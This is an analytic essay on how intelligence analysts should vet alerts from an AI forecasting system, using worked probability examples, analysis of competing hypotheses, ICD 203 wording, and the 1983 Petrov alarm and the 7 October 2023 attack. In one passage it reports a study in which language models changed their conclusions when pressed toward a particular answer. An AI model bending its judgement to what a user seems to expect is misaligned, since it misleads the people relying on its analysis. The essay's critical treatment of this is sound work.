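| Calibration | Alerts gave an average probability of 12%; attacks followed 8% |
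| Typical lead time | 3 days |
| Alerts that led to action | 14, of which 1 was followed by an attack and 3 led to weapons finds |
| Random checks without an alert | 100 district-weeks, no hidden attack (true rate could be up to 3.6%) |
| Known gaps | No drone attacks in the training data; no phone data from two districts |
| Model version | Version 3, unchanged during the year |

The onset row matters most to an analyst watching a quiet district, but it is based on only three cases. The sheet should show that number, because "67% of onsets" alone would make the result seem more reliable than it is.

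Someone other than the developer should fill in the sheet. When the developers retrain the model or move its threshold, the old figures no longer describe the system in use. The new version should have its own sheet, with the old one attached and clearly marked as the previous version's record.

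## How should an analyst check an alert before acting on it?

Suppose the 200-district system gives one district a 12% probability of an attack in the next seven days. The analyst sees from the track-record sheet that past alerts gave an average probability of 12% but attacks followed only 8% of them, so 8% is the better starting figure. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend that analysts treat a model's output as a data point to compare with others, not as finished intelligence.

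The procedure below starts with quick checks that might settle the matter. Corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not share the alert's data or origin, comes later because the analyst must first know which data the model used. This order is based on practical reasoning, not on a trial.

| Step | Reason | Finding that would change the analyst's mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the forecast | Nobody can check a vague alert | The warning period is nearly over, or the event is less serious than it sounded |
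| 2. Check the data | A fault can produce any score | The score drops below the threshold after a correction |
| 3. Find the inputs behind the score | They show where an error would matter most | One input accounts for the score and has a harmless cause |
| 4. Compare the base rate and past record | The model may do worse in this kind of district | Similar alerts were nearly always false, or often right |
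| 5. Ask whether the situation is new | The past record may not apply | The training data contain nothing comparable |
| 6. Seek corroboration | Only new information should move the probability | An independent source finds preparations, or a good one looks and finds none |
| 7. Compare rival explanations | Signs of an attack may fit other causes equally well | Evidence that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the rest |
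| 8. Decide, record and set a review | Time will run out before the evidence is complete | New evidence, or the end of the warning period |

### Restating the forecast and checking the data

The analyst begins by writing one sentence that gives the event, place, period and probability. Here it would be "an attack will kill at least one person in the district by midnight on Sunday, probability 12%". Writing this sentence often exposes a misunderstanding, since an official who hears "attack" may imagine a major assault when the model's label covers any attack that kills at least one person. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), which apply across British intelligence assessment, similarly ask for judgements that evidence could prove wrong, with a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe.

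The analyst next checks the raw records behind the latest inputs. If a phone company's feed fails for two days and then delivers three days of calls at once, traffic will seem to have tripled. One shooting can enter the system twice, through a police feed and a news feed. A broken sensor may leave a gap that the software stores as zero. In each case the analyst corrects the data and runs the model again.

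Planted material is harder to find. The analyst can ask who could have produced the input and how much effort and money it would have taken. One person can post fifty messages about troop movements in an afternoon, but moving real troops is expensive. If the messages turn out to be false, the analyst should remove them from the score but keep the case open, because somebody wanted the district to look dangerous, perhaps to draw attention away from another one.

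### Finding the inputs behind the score

A simple test is to set each input to its usual value, one at a time, and run the model again. In this example, the score falls from 12% to 10% with road traffic at its usual level, to 9% with social media posts at theirs, and to 0.5% with phone traffic at its usual level. The alert threshold is 2%, so the system would not have issued an alert if phone traffic had been normal.

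A single strong indicator can be right, but when an alert depends on one input, such as phone data, the analyst should check that input first. If the phone company has just opened a new mast in the district, the alert loses most of its support.

Removing inputs one at a time can mislead when they overlap. If the posts and the news feed describe the same convoy, the score will stay high when only one is removed, and the convoy will seem unimportant. The analyst should therefore also remove all inputs with the same origin at once.

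Some models are too complicated for this to be very informative. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for British intelligence by the Alan Turing Institute's security centre CETaS, mentions two common tools for explaining such models, LIME and SHAP. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases close to the one being checked. SHAP divides the score among the inputs by averaging what each input adds across many combinations. Both tools explain the model's behaviour, but neither can show whether the phone traffic is related to an attack.

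### Comparing similar cases

Precision can vary widely between districts even though it is 8% overall. Suppose 20 of the 200 districts had violence in the year before the record began, and seven of the ten recorded attacks happened there. The other 180 districts had three attacks in 9,000 district-weeks. If an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 90 in both groups, about 39% of alerts are true in the districts with earlier violence, compared with about 3% in the others.

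The multiplier probably differs between the two groups, because the model has already used recent violence to produce its score. The analyst can avoid assuming that it is the same by counting how many past alerts in similar districts came true, but dividing 109 alerts by type of district soon leaves very few for each type. The rest of this example keeps the overall figure of 8%.

An analyst should also be wary of a track-record sheet that nobody has updated for a year, because the model may have got worse since then. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases.

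### When the situation is new

The sheet for this system lists the lack of drone attacks in its training data as a known gap. If the alert may concern drones, or if a novelty detector has flagged the district, the likelihood ratio of 90 is no longer reliable. The analyst might put the true value anywhere between 5 and 90, which gives a starting probability between 0.5% and 8%.

Reporting the middle of that range as the answer would be a mistake, because the range reflects doubt about how well the model works here, and its lower end is a judgement rather than a measurement. In a very unusual case, the alert might carry no information, and the probability would stay at the base rate of 0.1%.

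The essay *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) suggests asking whether a tool's training data are comparable to the data it now receives. It points out that many intelligence questions concern situations with no precedent, for which analysts still need their traditional skills. The newer the situation, the more the analyst should rely on evidence from outside the model.

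### The arithmetic of corroboration

Suppose a patrol finds newly delivered rockets in the district, and such reports are ten times as common before attacks as in quiet weeks. By Bayes' rule, this likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds of an attack from about 0.09 to about 0.9, and the probability from 8% to about 47%.

A newspaper story about the jump in phone traffic adds no evidence for the alert if the phone data produced it. The journalist would have written the story whether or not anyone was planning an attack, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 8%. Analysts call it circular reporting when information comes back to them through another source and looks like confirmation.

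| What the analyst receives | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The patrol's own report | 10 | 47% |
| A news story based on the model's phone data | 1 | 8% |
| The patrol's report and two forwarded copies of it | 10 | 47% |
| The same three documents, wrongly counted as independent | 1,000 | 99% |

Many reports are partly independent. A villager who has heard about the patrol's discovery might pass on rumours of an attack. Once everyone knows about the rockets, such rumours might spread 60% of the time when an attack is coming and 50% of the time when it isn't. Their likelihood ratio would then be only 1.2, which would raise the probability of an attack from 47% to 52%.

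The figure of 10 for the patrol's report is an estimate. If the true figure is 5, the probability is 31%, and if it is 20, the probability is 64%. An analyst can rarely measure such figures, but can try a low value and a high one to see whether the decision changes.

### Tracing reports to their origin

For each report, the analyst asks who or what made the original observation, when, and how the information travelled from there. The analyst then counts separate observations rather than reports. If a partner service refuses to name its source, the analyst can ask whether the source is on a list of those the model already uses. Without an answer, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 10, and the probability anywhere from 8% to 47%.

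An alert can also lead to reports that seem to confirm it. Suppose the team sends the alert to a partner service, which tells its officers to watch the district. A few days later the partner reports "heightened concern" there, and a new analyst takes this as a second source. Hughes and colleagues describe two similar problems in AI systems. One model's output can become another model's input. A biased model can also influence which data an agency collects next, so that the new data share its bias and the model becomes more confident.

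Language models can help to sort large numbers of reports, but they may not recognise when one report repeats another. The benchmark *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tests this by varying the number of relayed reports separately from the number of independent ones. A model may also agree with whatever the analyst seems to expect. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading language models and found that those most likely to be correct under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pressed towards a particular answer. An analyst who asks a model for help should leave the alert out of the request and trace the few most important reports by hand.

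### When nobody can confirm the alert

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to detect any preparations that existed. Here are two invented ways of searching the district for preparations, both with a likelihood ratio of 10 when they find something.

| Quality of collection | Finds preparations before an attack | Reports them in a quiet week | Probability if it finds something | Probability if it finds nothing |
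|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 8% | 47% | 1.9% |
| Poor | 10% | 1% | 47% | 7.6% |

The starting probability is 8.3% before rounding. A search that finds nothing cuts it by more than three quarters if collection was good, but hardly changes it if collection was poor. A single satellite pass on a cloudy day, or one informant who lives in another town, counts as poor collection.

The analyst should estimate a search's chance of success before starting it, because afterwards they may be tempted to call a weak search thorough if it gave the expected answer.

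### Comparing rival explanations

Most false alerts have an ordinary cause, and finding it is often quicker than showing that no attack is coming. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* lists chance, flaws in the method and deliberate deception as other possible explanations for a result. It warns that people examine results less carefully when the results match their existing beliefs.

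In the district example, three explanations seem plausible after the alert: an attack, a harvest market, or an ordinary week with a fault in the phone data. This table uses invented figures to show how two possible discoveries would change their probabilities.

| Explanation | Probability now | Chance of extra lorries | Probability if lorries appear | Chance of families leaving at night | Probability if families leave |
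|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8% | 90% | 13% | 50% | 58% |
| Harvest market | 50% | 90% | 80% | 5% | 36% |
| Fault in the phone data | 42% | 10% | 7% | 1% | 6% |

Extra lorries are very likely before an attack, but they are just as likely before a market, so seeing them only raises the probability of an attack from 8% to 13%. Families would leave before only half of attacks, but their departure is much better evidence because they would rarely leave otherwise. The analyst should therefore ask local contacts about the families rather than use a satellite pass to count lorries.

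The figures have to describe new information. If the model already tracks lorries, seeing them again on the road tells the analyst nothing.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a related method called analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which the American analyst Richards Heuer developed. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe its eight steps:

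1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Make a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how consistent they are from −2 to 2.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to separate the hypotheses.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis and favour the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few important items meant something else.
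7. Report the conclusions.
8. List signs to watch for in future.

The method is most useful because it makes analysts compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis. *GroundWork* (2026), a paper about software that helps to fill in such tables, gives an example with two opposing five-year forecasts of magnet supply. The table showed that most of the evidence described problems that both forecasts assumed. Without this comparison, a long list of evidence for one side can look convincing even when it also fits the other.

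The scoring in step 5 is much weaker, because it leaves out positive ratings. Mandel and colleagues compare a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 with one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher, although almost nothing supports it.

ACH also has no step for considering base rates. Dhami et al. (2019) note that it will depart from Bayes' rule when the hypotheses start with very unequal probabilities, as they always do with rare attacks. If every piece of evidence is consistent with an attack, the attack hypothesis gets the best possible score, zero, whether attacks happen every week or once a century.

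### Does ACH help?

Mandel and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly chose half to receive ACH training and use the method, while the rest worked however they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detainee belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe.

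| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of four probabilities that should add up to 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between analysts' ratings of the evidence and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Users of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were much better at recognising which evidence was useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate. They did slightly worse on accuracy and on the total, though neither difference was statistically significant. Random guessing would have given an average error of 33 points.

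The test was artificial because analysts received every number they needed and knew that the detainee was telling the truth. It therefore couldn't show whether ACH helps people to think of a neglected explanation or to spot deception. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) ran a more realistic test in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, giving 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability. ACH again failed to make their probabilities more coherent.

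*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, offers a possible reason. It argues that Heuer's approach blames analytical failures on emotion and psychological bias and neglects errors of logic. That fits the tribe experiment, where the analysts judged the evidence well but combined it badly.

Two simple corrections improved accuracy far more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, changing them as little as possible. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Much of the gain from averaging came from cancelling out individual errors, since averaging random answers also reduced their error.

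Most of the benefit of averaging analysts' answers came from the first two or three people, so a warning team doesn't need 50. A good compromise is to keep the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) table but replace the ratings with rough probabilities, include the base rate, and ask two colleagues to fill in their own copies before anyone compares answers.

### Putting the judgement into words

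The analyst then has to tell an official what the result means. In the United States, the standard for this is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Later amendments include a requirement for annual training, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive as in force in April 2026. Britain uses the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which had not been updated by June 2026.

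Both documents match words to ranges of probability. This is how they would describe the figures in the district example:

| Probability | American term | British term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, before the alert | Below the lowest band, which starts at 1% | Remote chance |
| 0.5%, if the alert is weak evidence | Below the lowest band | Remote chance |
| 8%, after a normal alert | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Between "remote chance" (up to about 5%) and "highly unlikely" (from about 10%) |
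| 47%, after the patrol's report | Roughly even chance (45–55%) | Realistic possibility (about 40% to just under 50%) |

These scales suit ordinary judgements better than rare events. A risk could rise fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4%, and still be called a "remote chance". An alert is clearer if it gives the word, the number and the usual risk together, as in "very unlikely, at about 8%, but about 80 times the normal risk for a week". The British guidance prefers words because numbers can seem too precise when most judgements don't come from quantitative data. That reason is fair in general, but it applies less to alerts because a model's track record is quantitative.

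The analyst also needs to state likelihood and confidence separately. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. In the British system, analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. After the patrol's report, the analyst might write: "There is a roughly even chance of an attack in the district by Sunday. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it depends on one patrol and on a model whose training data included no drone attacks."

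ICD 203 also requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions, describe the quality of their sources, including possible deception, and assess plausible alternatives. Under the directive, assessing alternatives is particularly important when an unlikely event would have serious effects. Where appropriate, the report should name indicators that would change the judgement.

### Reporting the AI's part in the judgement

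Hughes and colleagues recommend simplifying the technical measures in stages. The analyst sees details such as precision and recall at different thresholds, then summarises them as the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. These combine into a single rating of statistical confidence, which helps determine the wording of the final report. Officials get a report that a non-specialist can understand, and they can ask for the technical details.

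This layered approach makes sense, but the single rating could hide important differences in how well the model performs. A model might be accurate and consistent in violent districts but miss most outbreaks of violence in peaceful ones. The rating should therefore describe the model's record in cases like the one the analyst is checking.

The advice comes partly from an exercise with 16 senior British officials, who had to respond to invented results from an AI system in a scenario about election security. Their technical knowledge varied widely, and the experts dominated the discussion. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel confident making a decision. All the officials were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and wanted other kinds of sources to support them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know researchers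 are watching. Officials may also have become more used to AI since the study appeared in April 2024.

The study called for official guidance on how to express uncertainty in AI-derived intelligence and when to tell officials that AI played a part. The two British documents from 2025 and ICD 203 do not mention AI. Until published standards cover these questions, a sensible rule is to disclose the model's role whenever the conclusion would be different without the model.

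### Matching the response to the probability

The officials in the exercise considered AI results useful for starting an investigation but insufficient on their own for high-stakes action. One reason for this distinction is that the threshold for acting, F ÷ (F + M), depends on the response. F is the harm the response does if no attack comes, and M is the harm from not having responded if one does. The values below are invented.

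| Response | Example | F | M | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more | Request a satellite image | 1 | 399 | 0.25% |
| Notify | Warn the district commander | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| Take precautions | Add patrols and stock the hospital | 40 | 960 | 4% |
| Act | Evacuate the town | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

At 8%, the analyst can justify every action except the evacuation. At 47%, the evacuation is a close call, and it would be worth getting buses ready while looking for one more independent source.

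The table also helps when the analyst is unsure how reliable the model is. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%, a satellite image is worthwhile across the whole range, but extra patrols are worthwhile only near the top. The patrol's report would raise the range to about 5% to 47%, which would justify precautions even if the alert was weak evidence.

Whether a step can be reversed matters as much as its cost. Commanders can send extra patrols home if the threat disappears, but they can't undo an air strike. Once they take an irreversible step, later information can't change the decision, and the step may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. The analyst should count both effects in F. Steps that harm people, such as arrests or strikes, also need legal grounds, which a probability can't provide, however high it is. Notification may also be required, since ODNI has a separate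 directive on the duty to warn.

Proctor similarly matches kinds of warning to decisions. Exploratory warning informs planning and resource allocation. Transition warning follows a specific threat closely and informs preventive action. Dynamic warning helps commanders position forces during a crisis. Explicit warning clearly and persuasively informs the people who have the authority to act. Proctor also argues that warning should focus on what is possible more than on what is probable. At a probability of 8%, an analyst who reported only the most likely outcome would predict a quiet week and might discourage precautions that were worth taking.

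Hughes and colleagues warn that confirming AI results by hand could use up the time that AI saves. This system typically gives three days' warning, so an analyst who waits four days for the next satellite pass will usually have done nothing before the event. The analyst should instead recommend cheap, reversible precautions at once and continue checking while they are under way.

### Recording the decision and reviewing it

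The analyst should record the original forecast, the probability after each step, the origin of every report, the explanations considered and the action taken. The UK government's standards require analysts to keep a fully referenced version of their work that includes evidence against their judgement. The analyst should write the record before the outcome is known, because afterwards a lucky guess looks the same as a sound judgement.

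The analyst should also set a time to review the alert, no later than when the next evidence is expected. The probability of an attack falls as the warning period passes without one. If the risk is spread evenly over seven days, a 47% probability falls to about 20% for the last two days after five days without an attack. A score that is still high may be based on old data, so the analyst should run the model again.

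The AI's original score can still have too much influence when analysts review an alert. Hughes and colleagues give the example of officials who continue to fear an imminent attack because of an early AI report, even after human analysts have found a lower risk. An analyst can guard against this by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the score to assess the evidence. ICD 203 requires analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from the previous one, so their report should state which evidence changed and how much it moved the probability.

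## What do the 1983 missile alarm and the 7 October 2023 attack show about checking warnings?

The false missile alarm of 26 September 1983 and the failure to expect Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 are evidence about how people judge machine alerts and unusual signs. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly dismissed a computer's warning of nuclear attack. Israeli officers explained away signs of the Hamas attack before it happened. Nobody has shown that a modern AI model caused either the false alarm or the Israeli failure.

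### The alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union had two ways to detect American missiles. Its radars could pick up warheads once they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders up to 15 minutes to decide what to do. Its satellites detected the hot gases of a launch with infrared sensors and could extend the warning to about 30 minutes, but they had joined the warning system only in 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked the satellites' warnings.

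Shortly after midnight, the system reported one launch from the United States, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says the alarm came when Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was cover for an invasion. The General Staff seems to have been calling Petrov for more information.

Petrov believed the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, and five missiles were far too few. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radar showed nothing unusual. He told his superiors the alarm was false.

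At first, the empty radar screen was only weak evidence that the alarm was false. If satellites gave 30 minutes of warning and radar gave 15, a real attack would also have left the screen empty for about the first 15 minutes. During that time, Petrov could judge the alarm only by the number of missiles reported and his doubts about the equipment.

Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana caused the alarm. The satellite, the base and the sun were almost exactly in line, so the clouds could reflect sunlight into the infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce such light, but near the autumn equinox it had the opposite effect. The National Security Archive also reports that an investigation traced the alarm to sunlight on cloud tops.

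New "launches" appeared as different clouds reflected sunlight. The five reports therefore had the same cause and were no stronger evidence of an attack than one. More clouds might have produced many more reports, which would have made Petrov's main argument much weaker.

### Two kinds of sensor

A common safeguard in missile warning is to confirm an attack only when two sensors that work on different physical principles, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, both detect it. American specialists call this dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud can fool an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce the radar echo of a warhead.

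Suppose each sensor system falsely reports an attack on one night in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both systems will do so together on only one night in a million. But if both depend on a program that fails on one night in 10,000 and makes both report an attack, joint false alarms will be about 100 times as common. The rule also has drawbacks. If each system independently detects 95% of real attacks, the two together confirm only about 90%, and waiting for radar uses up half of the 30 minutes.

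The year after the alarm, the Soviet Union apparently stationed another satellite over the eastern Atlantic. Forden and colleagues explain that this guaranteed two very different views of the American missile fields, at least one of them free of reflections. This dealt well with sunlight reflected off clouds, but a second infrared satellite is a less independent check than a radar, because a fault in infrared sensing or shared software could affect both satellites.

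The same concern applies to proposals to use AI in nuclear warning. Agahi describes several, including software that would combine satellite and radar data, compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier ones, or recognise a faulty sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks.

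Such software could reduce false alarms. It would have helped less in 1983 if its developers had trained it only on the new satellites' data, which contained few examples of equinox reflections. Combining the sensors' data could also weaken the two-sensor rule. If one model turns satellite and radar data into a single score, an error in the model affects how both are interpreted, and the operator may not notice that the radar screen is empty. It would be safer to show the two readings separately, with the model's score as an extra.

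Agahi also warns that a system may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. Petrov's argument about five missiles depended on that kind of context.

### The plan and the warnings before 7 October

Israel's problem in 2023 was different, because it had already held Hamas's plan for more than a year. An inquiry by Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, found that Israel had obtained one version of the plan in 2018 and another in 2022, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). Israeli officials called it "Jericho Wall".

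Most senior officers who discussed Hamas's attack plan thought it described forces that the group hoped to build, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, which draws on testimony to a military review. Only two or three junior intelligence staff insisted that Hamas could carry it out. The army's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack assumed six to eight crossing points and several dozen attackers. Military Strategy Magazine puts the real figures at 30 or more crossing points and about 4,000 attackers.

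Some officers who reviewed the 2022 version of Hamas's attack plan did not know that Israel had found the core of the plan four years earlier, so they could not tell how long Hamas had been working on it. Herzi Halevi, the head of Israel's armed forces, first heard of the plan after the war had begun.

One of the junior staff, known publicly as "Vav", was an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. According to Fabian's *Gaza Division intel officer on October 7 formally dismissed from the IDF*, the unit issued a dossier on 19 September 2023 about Hamas's training for a large invasion, which included practice raids on towns and army posts. Vav then warned several officers by email that Hamas forces had practised the plan and could carry it out on command. She thought there might be too little time to prevent an attack and suggested preparing to limit the damage. The intelligence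 officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary".

Vav's case was stronger than the document alone. Armed groups write many plans they never use, but fewer go on to rehearse them.

The army set up "red teams" to argue against the accepted view, but at the end of September these teams largely agreed that Hamas was not seeking a major escalation.

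### An earlier false alarm?

An alert in the spring of 2023 may have made officers more sceptical of later warnings. DT Next's *Hamas onslaught was originally planned for April 5* relays an Israeli television report that military intelligence noticed signs of an attack planned for Passover and raised the alert. Hamas then cancelled the attack, and the military considered the alert a false alarm. If the report is right, this was a clear case of the warning paradox.

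Later evidence makes that account doubtful. Ynet reports that Hamas postponed the Passover attack to better prepare its elite Nukhba force. Ynet's article on the plan adds that neither military intelligence nor the Shin Bet realised at the time how close Hamas had come to attacking. That finding is based on wartime investigations and intelligence gathered in Gaza, whereas the television report relied on unnamed soldiers. Israel may well have raised an alert that spring, but the alert probably didn't stop the attack.

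### The night before the attack

The best-known sign on the night before the attack was the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Ilnai (2026), in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, reports that the Shin Bet had planted the cards in a long and expensive operation to get warning of Nukhba activity. This timeline combines Ilnai's account with those in Michigan Public and The Jerusalem Post's *Timeline probes October 6, hours leading up to October 7 massacre*.

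| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 p.m. | Yaron Finkelman, head of the army's Southern Command, learns of the SIM cards |
| Midnight | Finkelman and his intelligence chief consider a minor attack, an exercise and a local raid by at most dozens of fighters; they plan a full assessment for 10 a.m. |
| 2:30 a.m. | Finkelman moves the assessment forward to 3 a.m. |
| 3:03 a.m. | The Shin Bet tells other security bodies that the signs could point to offensive activity |
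| About 3:30 to 4 a.m. | Halevi and Finkelman discuss the signs and agree on limited reinforcements |
| 4:30 a.m. | The Shin Bet's chief briefs deputies; at some point that night a small team goes to the border |
| 6:29 a.m. | Hamas attacks |

The three explanations being considered at midnight before the 7 October attack did not include a mass invasion, so no evidence that night could have made it the leading explanation.

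Officers were reassured because earlier activations of SIM cards had accompanied exercises. The Shin Bet counted 45 cards activated from the evening of 5 October onwards and found a similar number from a year before. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) had reported far more cards than on earlier occasions, over a wider area. The Shin Bet's count is probably more reliable because it is exact and comes from an official inquiry, although the agency was examining its own failure.

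The military's own inquiry, published in February 2025, contradicts early accounts, such as Israel Hayom's *The signs were there* (2024), which suggested that officers looked for more signs and found nothing important. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that intelligence officials had at least five signs, including suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket forces, and explained each one by pointing to similar incidents in the past. There were also many reassuring signs.

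The Jerusalem Post describes more indicators from a General Staff investigation, such as emojis used to tell Hamas fighters to assemble. That investigation also used intelligence collected during the war, so its list isn't a reliable record of what analysts knew that night.

Halevi was uneasy before the call and wrote himself a note, "Do not think this is nothing", listing two places that worried him, a beach and a tunnel. He approved an extra drone and asked for ground troops at both, but Ilnai reports that neither place got them. Finkelman recalled brigade commanders but left battalion commanders on leave. The 671 soldiers with the Gaza Division stayed at their normal readiness.

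Officers held back partly because visible preparations might have revealed that Israel was tracking the SIM cards. They also feared that Hamas would mistake the preparations for an Israeli attack. The military inquiry concluded that the army could have improved its readiness without exposing its sources.

### The same reasoning, with opposite results

Petrov and the Israeli officers all judged that a warning didn't match the attack they expected. Petrov expected hundreds of missiles and had reports of five. The Israelis thought Hamas wanted calm and could manage only a small raid. A rule of trusting experienced people over strange signals would have worked in 1983 and failed in 2023, while a rule of acting on every serious signal would have done the reverse.

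However, the Soviet expectation was better founded than the Israeli one. A first strike with five missiles would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate with almost everything it had, so there was good reason not to expect one. The Israeli expectation of a small raid conflicted with a detailed plan in the army's own files and with exercises that matched it. Officers could have noticed that conflict before the attack.

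An enemy can exploit even a good strategic argument for dismissing a warning. Military Strategy Magazine applies the "risk paradox" of the scholar Michael Handel, which holds that the more reckless an attack looks, the less the victim prepares for it, and so the less risky it becomes. Israeli officers judged that the 7 October plan would fail against an alert army, but gave too little thought to what would happen if the army was not alert. Similarly, an enemy who knew that Soviet officers would dismiss an alert of five missiles might have tried a small attack on the Soviet leadership.

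The paradox is a reason to work out what an attack would need to succeed and check whether those conditions exist. Some of them existed on 7 October 2023, a holiday weekend when many soldiers were at home. The paradox isn't a reason to believe every far-fetched warning, because most far-fetched attacks never happen.

### Checks that were possible beforehand

The first thing to check is how likely a second source was to detect a real attack. Suppose the probability of an attack is 5% before the check in both cases. If a radar detects 99% of real missile attacks and falsely reports an attack in 0.1% of quiet periods, the probability falls to about 0.05% when the radar shows nothing after enough time to detect an attack.

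Israel had no comparable source in Gaza. Its human sources were poor, and the military inquiry found that Unit 8200 had deliberately not tracked lower-ranking Hamas members. If a search that night had a 30% chance of finding clear preparations before an attack and a 3% chance of reporting them on a quiet night, finding nothing would have lowered the probability of an attack only from 5% to 3.7%. Officers therefore had little reason to be reassured when they found nothing.

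They could also have considered the signs together. Suppose the normal risk of an attack on any night is 0.1%, and each of five signs is three times as likely before an attack. One sign raises the risk to only 0.3%, which is easy to dismiss. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 243 and raise the risk to about 20%. The real figure would have been lower, because an exercise could produce several of the signs at once and because there were also reassuring signs. But explaining each sign separately was bound to make the danger look small. The inquiry found that few people had all the information, and that an alert would probably have gone out if a single authority had held all of it.

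As with the Soviet record before the Cuban missile crisis, even ten harmless SIM activations would not have ruled out a substantial risk of attack. A more informative question would have been what else had happened on those earlier nights, including whether rocket units had moved then too.

The two cases differ most clearly in the consequences of a mistake, which officials could have weighed without knowing whether either warning was true. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, he might have contributed to a nuclear retaliation that nobody could undo, while waiting for the radar would have taken minutes. In Israel, commanders could have woken soldiers, moved them to defensive positions and stood them down the next morning if no attack came. The main risk was losing a valuable source.

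Losing the source would have been a real harm, but how much that mattered depended on how bad an attack the officers thought they might miss. If losing the source is one fiftieth as bad as missing an invasion, raising readiness is justified once the probability of invasion reaches about 2%. If the worst they can imagine is a raid only four times as bad as losing the source, the threshold is 20%. Because the officers underestimated the size of a possible attack, raising readiness seemed less worthwhile to them than it was.

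### Guarding against hindsight

The true signals are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. Nobody has published how often five similar signs appeared together without an attack following, or how many warnings from junior analysts turned out to be wrong. Without those figures, we can't calculate how reliable the signs were. We also can't tell from Vav's correct warning, or McCone's in 1962, how often to trust a dissenter.

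A panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 military inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* quotes the panel's conclusion that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". That conclusion is convincing about the invasion plan and the training, because both were documented before the attack, but less so about the ambiguous signs of the final night, because the panel already knew what they had meant.

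A fairer test would be to give experienced officers the files from that night and from several nights of Hamas exercises, with dates and identifying details removed, and ask them which night came before an attack. If they couldn't tell, the case for raising readiness would depend more on the consequences of being wrong than on the signs.

Petrov's decision was reasonable given what he knew. But the absence of missiles doesn't prove that his reasoning was sound, because an officer who dismissed the alarm out of dislike for computers would also have been right.

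The record on Israel is still incomplete. Karmel reports in *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* that parliament voted 65 to 50 in November 2026 to advance a bill for an independent commission that could compel witnesses to testify. The commission could also examine the political leadership, which the military inquiries could not do.

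## Do human checks catch the model's errors?

Petrov rejected a false alarm, and the Israeli officers explained away true warning signs. Two cases aren't enough to estimate how often people accept false alarms or dismiss true ones, but experiments can measure those rates, at least for simpler tasks.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It can make people act on wrong advice, or overlook a danger because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the output too readily, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after many have turned out to be false.

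### Following wrong advice

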